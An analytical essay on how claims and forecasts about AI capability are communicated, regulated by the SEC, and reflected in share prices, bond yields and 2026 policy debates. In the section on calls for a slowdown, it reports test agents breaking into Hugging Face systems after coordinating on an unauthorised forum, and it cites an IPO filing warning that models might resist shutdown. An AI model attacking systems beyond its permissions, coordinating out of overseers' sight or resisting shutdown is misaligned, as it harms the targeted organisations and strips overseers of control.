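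METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeds at about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and at about 80% of those that take 70 minutes. The tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. METR had few very long tasks, so a test with more of them could change the estimate considerably.

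A common underclaim is "AI makes experienced programmers slower". With the missing parts restored, it becomes:

In a trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks on projects they knew well when they could use the AI tools of the time. In a second experiment, published in February 2026, developers from the same group took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment may have missed the largest gains. A new randomised trial without this problem would replace both results.

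The accurate statements are much longer. A headline can't fit every part, but it can usually fit the model version, the date and the success rate, and the rest can follow in the text.

It matters whether a limit has been measured in current models or is claimed for all future AI, because different evidence would overturn each. *VIALS* (2026) tests how well models interpret images from the life sciences. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 1 to 5. Even among answers rated 4 or 5, accuracy was at most 30%. This is a serious weakness for a laboratory that wants to check only the low-confidence answers, but a newer model could overcome it by getting most of its high-confidence answers right. The claim that AI can never detect its own errors would need a separate argument for why better training could not help.

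A statement about the future should define the event and give a date, a probability and any conditions. A common summary of the LEAP panel's forecasts, "Experts expect AGI by 2050", gives only the date. It doesn't define AGI or mention that the forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the panel's answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

### How readers react to stated uncertainty

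Many experts leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

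On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the single figure and the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the writers of the report was almost the same with the range as with the single figure, and slightly lower with the sentence.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the results of the four online experiments and measured each effect in standard deviations, which show how much answers vary between people. Expressing uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while expressing it in words lowered trust by 0.55. The corresponding effects on trust in the source were 0.03 and 0.21. Prior attitudes to immigration affected how much people trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it.

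The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so "about 12 hours" is a poor warning. In one experiment, giving the central figure with the two ends of the range did not significantly reduce trust in the number, while writing the same range with a plus-or-minus sign did. The range ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a nearly 13-fold difference. The interval for Opus 4.6 is proportionally about as wide, which suggests that METR and journalists could publish it without losing much trust.

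The experiments used official statistics about the past and present, and people may react differently to a forecast of AI capability, especially from a company with something to sell. Doubling the width of the range also did not make readers see the number as significantly less certain, so a writer should explain what a wide range means for the decision, for example that the true time horizon could be less than half the central figure or more than five times as long.

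High trust is not always the right aim, because readers should trust a poor estimate less. The verbal statement may have lowered trust partly because it was less informative. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 1% or 50%.

### Expressing confidence in the International AI Safety Report

The main international assessment of AI mostly expresses uncertainty in words. In its summary, Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks and that it is "plausible" that progress will slow or speed up, without giving percentages for either word. People differ a lot in what they take "likely" to mean, and a planner cannot compare the word with a probability threshold.

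The word "reliably" causes a similar problem. When Bengio and colleagues write that agents can reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks, they seem to mean a success rate of about 80%, which a hospital would not consider reliable for sending letters about drug doses.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a more formal system, labeling statements with one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) explains that the level depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how far experts agree. The IPCC has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

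Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, whereas the evidence on risks from future advances comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They use outside forecasts and scenarios, and they list evidence gaps in each section. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they write that these gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

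Confidence labels on each main finding would help readers who look up a single claim, but a label based on 2025 evidence could be out of date within months. Expert agreement is a weak guide to confidence, because most forecasters in this field have recently been wrong in the same direction. Readers may also mistake low confidence for low probability. For example, several developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the poor evidence in that case did not mean the danger was small.

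### Forecasts made to investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States have legal reasons to describe both the present and the future carefully. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives some protection to forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans. Investors generally cannot win a lawsuit over a projection that proves wrong if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful cautionary language. The company has to name important factors that could make the result differ, which is close to stating what would overturn the forecast. Investors also lose if they cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false.

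This protection, known as a safe harbour, does not cover statements of present fact. "Our model will handle most customer calls by 2028" may qualify, but "our model handles most customer calls" does not, even with warnings attached. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can still take action.

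Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the legal protection it gives forecasts. Buyers in an IPO have no history of public reports to compare with the company's forecasts. The company may still publish forecasts, and a court may still consider specific warnings. But the company has less protection if its forecasts mislead investors, and it can be liable for a false statement of fact in its registration document even if it did not know the statement was false.

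Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, is a registration document of this kind, so the safe harbour does not cover its forecasts. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown, and that it may not have time to evaluate new models properly if AI speeds up their development. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

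Newport would presumably see such warnings as marketing, whereas thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A list of risk factors cannot settle this, because a company has little to lose by listing a risk, may gain protection in court, and usually gives no probabilities. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, lists extinction alongside Dario Amodei's reputation.

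Descriptions of past events are more useful to a planner. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic reports in the filing that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets, with a few successful intrusions. That description includes a date, a tool and a rough success rate. US courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened.

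### Enforcement against false AI claims

Most cases so far have involved false statements about the present. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) also describes the case of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. He allegedly told investors that AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors say the true rate of automation was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first such case to head for trial instead of settling, so it may show how far liability for AI claims extends.

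The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 but brought three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two concerned alleged online scams. In one, the defendants claimed that AI trading signals were 98% accurate on a platform where, according to the SEC, no trading took place.

The third case also concerned a forecast. GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI models, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors and projected revenue of as much as $250 million by 2024. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the projections had no reasonable basis, partly because the marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in total, and neither he nor the company admitted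 the allegations. Because the SEC alleged negligence, it did not need to show intent to deceive. A company can therefore face SEC action over a forecast if it cannot explain how it arrived at the number.

Private lawsuits add to the pressure not to overstate what AI can do. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that AI-related class actions by investors more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. An academic who cites a three-year-old failure as if it described current models faces no similar penalty, so planners have to check the dates of reported failures without much help from regulators.

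On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) suggests that future cases may concern companies with real AI but opaque finances. For example, a chip maker that lends money to its customers could report genuine sales and still mislead investors about how much of the demand it had financed.

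## How such statements have moved markets and policy

Investors who sue over a misleading statement usually have to show how much it moved the share price. Lawyers and economists estimate this with an event study, and the same method can test whether forecasts of rapid AI progress, or reports that AI disappoints, affect markets. Laws have no daily price, so the evidence about policy comes from survey experiments and the order of events.

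### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return with the return that the wider market's movement would lead an analyst to expect. If *R* is the share's return on the day of a statement and *M* the market's, the abnormal return is

*AR* = *R* − (α + β*M*).

The analyst estimates α and β from earlier months. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move, and β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. For an event that lasts several days, the analyst adds up the daily abnormal returns.

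On 27 January 2025, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% while the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell about 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, and its expected return is close to zero when the market is flat, the market accounts for 3 percentage points of the fall and the other 14 are abnormal. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 points on ordinary days, an abnormal fall of 14 points is very unlikely to be chance.

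The formula's main weakness is that it cannot separate the effect of one piece of news from the effect of everything else investors learned that day. A shorter window includes less unrelated news but can miss the reaction. Investors blamed the January fall on R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a week earlier, so a three-day window around the release would have missed the fall. Subtracting the market's return can also hide part of an effect, since a forecast about AI may move the whole index.

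Averaging over many events helps because unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) averages over 29 releases of frontier models. Over three days, shares that had recently moved most closely with AI beat those that had moved least closely by about 1.1 percentage points. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the gap was only 0.3 points. AI news therefore seems to move share prices, but the average release has a small effect compared with the scares that make headlines.

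### Three scares in share prices

The DeepSeek scare began with the company's report that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this as the full cost of developing a frontier model, although DeepSeek had excluded its earlier research and experiments. Investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips. The evidence supported the claim that training had become cheaper, but not the conclusion that chip sales would fall. Nvidia's shares regained most of their loss within a month, and the five largest US buyers increased their capital expenditure by about two-thirds that year.

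In August 2025, people worried that AI did too little. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users found it disappointing. A report from MIT's NANDA project then claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and on 19 August the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 1.5%. The 95% figure was misleading because it included organisations that had never piloted a specialised AI tool. Only 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use, so about a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The sample was also small. The Nasdaq recovered in under two weeks, helped by a speech in which the head of the US central bank hinted at lower interest rates. Investors were already anticipating that speech on the 19th, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the report caused.

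The fall in software shares in early 2026 was slower and much larger. Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own software instead of paying for subscriptions. The S&P 500's software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026). The UK broker Hargreaves Lansdown calculates in *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026) that the average software share was down 27% for the year on 10 April, while the S&P 500 was never down by more than 7%. If software shares normally move in line with the market, something other than the market's decline caused at least 20 points of the fall.

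On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as if in June 2028. In its story, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, consumers have cut their spending, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak in October 2026. The next day the Dow Jones fell more than 800 points, and one popular explanation was the essay. DePorre (2026) called it the primary reason, while noting that Citrini had clearly said it was not a prediction.

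The fall in software shares began before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have started it. CNBC (2026) reported on 4 February that fears of AI were weighing on the shares, and on 13 February Fortune (2026) described a $1 trillion shock to the market. New uncertainty about tariffs also worried investors on the day the Dow fell, according to Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay may have partly caused that week's dip, and the timing does not support a stronger claim.

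By the autumn the average software share had regained about 94% of its loss. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's profit growth in 2026 from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%, and several told CNA that the fears had been overdone. But software shares were still about 15 points behind the S&P 500, which had risen 13% over the year. According to Hargreaves Lansdown, investors were paying 16.7 times expected yearly profits for the typical software company, compared with 26.6 times in January and 17.5 times at the April low. Investors seem to expect good profits soon but still doubt that they will last, and a good year in 2026 is weak evidence against a story about 2028.

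### Bond yields around model releases

Share prices mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about particular companies. US government bonds have no direct link to AI, so if AI news moves them, investors may expect AI to change the whole economy. In the simplest economic model, leaving out uncertainty, the yield on a long-term bond after inflation is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *p*.

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and *p* is the yearly probability of an event that makes savings pointless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Forecasts that AI will bring great wealth or human extinction should therefore both raise yields.

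Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, instead found that yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around major AI model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. They studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model.

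They used two tests to check whether chance could produce such a fall. In a permutation test, they compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates that had the same number of releases in each year. In a time-shift test, they kept the real dates but moved the bond data by up to 199 trading days. They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier ("faster") or later ("slower") around each one. The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

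| Releases | Days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 "slower" | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the shorter window and the "faster" releases, but weak elsewhere. The first version of the paper, from 2025, covered releases in 2023 and 2024. In newer data, yields also fell around the "faster" releases of 2025. Dropping any one, two or three releases does not change the direction of the result, though it sometimes makes the result statistically insignificant.

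Investors' thinking is much less clear. With γ at 2, the model implies that an average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or *p* by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points. An investor who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5%, which is hard to believe when hopes for AI have helped push US shares to record highs.

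Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that do not require such pessimism. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, leaving the more cautious people who buy bonds with poorer prospects. Rich shareholders may also save much of what they gain and put some of it into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. They suggest that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

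*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Bond yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of general AI moved in much the same way around both kinds of release. The paper also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, although the other study's strongest result depends on that division. The studies' different samples may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, a planner should not treat a fall in bond yields as a forecast about AI.

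### Telling the public that AI is near

Voters appear to respond less than investors. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults and randomly varied what they were told about when human-level AI might arrive. The dates ranged from 2026 to 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People who read about earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income did not change meaningfully. Neither did their views on when automation would cost people jobs.

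The forecasts did not change people's beliefs about timing, so the experiment can't show how people would vote if they expected automation within two years. The sample was also too small to reliably detect small effects. If the researchers divided it into four equal groups, a comparison of two groups could miss differences below about 0.16 standard deviations. The survey covered help for workers and came before the AI security incidents of 2026, so it is a poor guide to support for safety rules today.

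Stories may work better than dates. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policy futures for science funding and satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading a short description, writing the story made the two risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing on an unrelated subject, the science stories' effect on attitudes could have been due to chance.

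The results may help explain why a fictional account of 2028 alarmed investors who had seen plenty of forecasts, though neither topic was AI policy. They are also a reason to be careful with scenarios, because a vivid story makes a future feel closer without making it more likely.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised forum and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026). In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade.

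On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work permanently inside the companies with employee-like access, that the companies coordinate on safety standards, and that governments cooperate more. Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, INTC, AMD* notes that he did not call for a halt to training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. China dismissed such concerns as "fearmongering", according to Mint's *US market crash*.

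When US markets opened on Monday, investors traded companies according to how they expected an AI slowdown to affect them. A fund of chip makers fell 5.6% and a fund of software companies rose 5% (Asianet Newsable, *NOW, INTU, ADBE, CRM Stocks Surge As AI Pacing Debate Hammers Chips*). Nvidia fell by more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Some investors thought the big cloud companies could profit by spending less on AI, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

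Expectations that the US central bank would raise interest rates that week were also moving prices that day. But higher rates would normally hurt both software and chip shares, so they do not explain a gap of more than ten points between the two. Software shares had also dropped earlier that month, when GPT-6 Astra revived fears that AI would replace software companies' products. That drop, together with the rise after a call for slower AI, is fairly good evidence that beliefs about the pace of AI were driving software shares.

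The reaction was not unusually large for the year. Chip shares had their worst day since early July, but they were already 14% below their June record before the essay appeared (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). Most of the investors quoted in the article expected any fall to be brief. Bank of America told clients to ignore the "noise" because it expected the industry to regulate itself without slowing investment much.

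Shares in cybersecurity companies rose even more than those of other software companies. CrowdStrike rose 15% and Palo Alto Networks 13%. Exame attributes this to the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei had cited as a main reason to slow down. The attack and METR's findings were already public, however, so investors learned little new about the incident. They may have concluded from the essay that companies would spend more on defence. The fall in chip shares reflects a forecast of slower growth, but the rise in security shares depends on both the forecast and the incident. One day's prices are not enough to separate the two effects.

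Governments responded quickly but required little of the companies. The Associated Press reported that Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. On 29 September, President Trump said that he would never "stifle" AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution. Later that day, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included internal and external reviews of their technology. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Trump promising not to support "guardrails" and arguing that the United States was "leading by a lot". Later in the year, Anthropic asked Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

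On 3 December, officials and six of the companies set deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board should meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments requires anyone to slow down. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's proposed evaluators but may be less independent, because the company chooses and pays it.

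The summer's incidents probably influenced the accord more than the forecasts did. Researchers and company leaders had predicted dangerous AI for years without getting such an agreement, but the accord came within three months of the Hugging Face attack. In it, the companies promised controls to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what had happened in July. The accord's published commitments include nothing on mass unemployment, the danger that had frightened investors in February.

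The forecasts may still have mattered, because they gave officials a reason to treat the attack as an early sign of something worse rather than just an unusual hack. Amodei's essay combined the forecasts with the attack, so nobody can tell from this one case how the government would have responded to either alone. An agreement after a serious incident that nobody had predicted would be evidence that incidents can lead to agreements without forecasts.

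### Who gains from being believed

Almost everyone in this dispute had money or power at stake. A company that calls its models dangerous also advertises that they are powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rich developers can also afford strict audits more easily than new competitors can. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the fear of runaway AI, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that the leading laboratories would carry on regardless and that the cybersecurity industry should make AI development safer, not slower, a view that benefits his company if customers share it.

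People can learn less from a statement when the speaker has something to gain by making it. If a speaker would issue a warning with probability *a* when the danger was real and *b* when it was not, someone who hears the warning should multiply the odds of danger by *a*/*b*. For a company that would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the odds rise by half. A listener who had thought the danger 20% likely should then think it about 27% likely.

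Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative, because a speaker who doesn't believe the warning has little reason to take them. If a company would delay a product 30% of the time when the danger was real but only 5% of the time when it wasn't, a delay multiplies the odds that the danger is real by six, and the same listener should raise their estimate from 20% to 60%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is better evidence of real concern than the essay. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety is also better evidence than the essay, although a company may postpone a share sale for other reasons.

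The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. Huang would probably play down the case for a slowdown even if he privately worried about the danger, so his reassurance should hardly change anyone's mind. A warning from Nvidia would be much stronger evidence than one from Anthropic, because Nvidia would lose sales if its customers acted on it.
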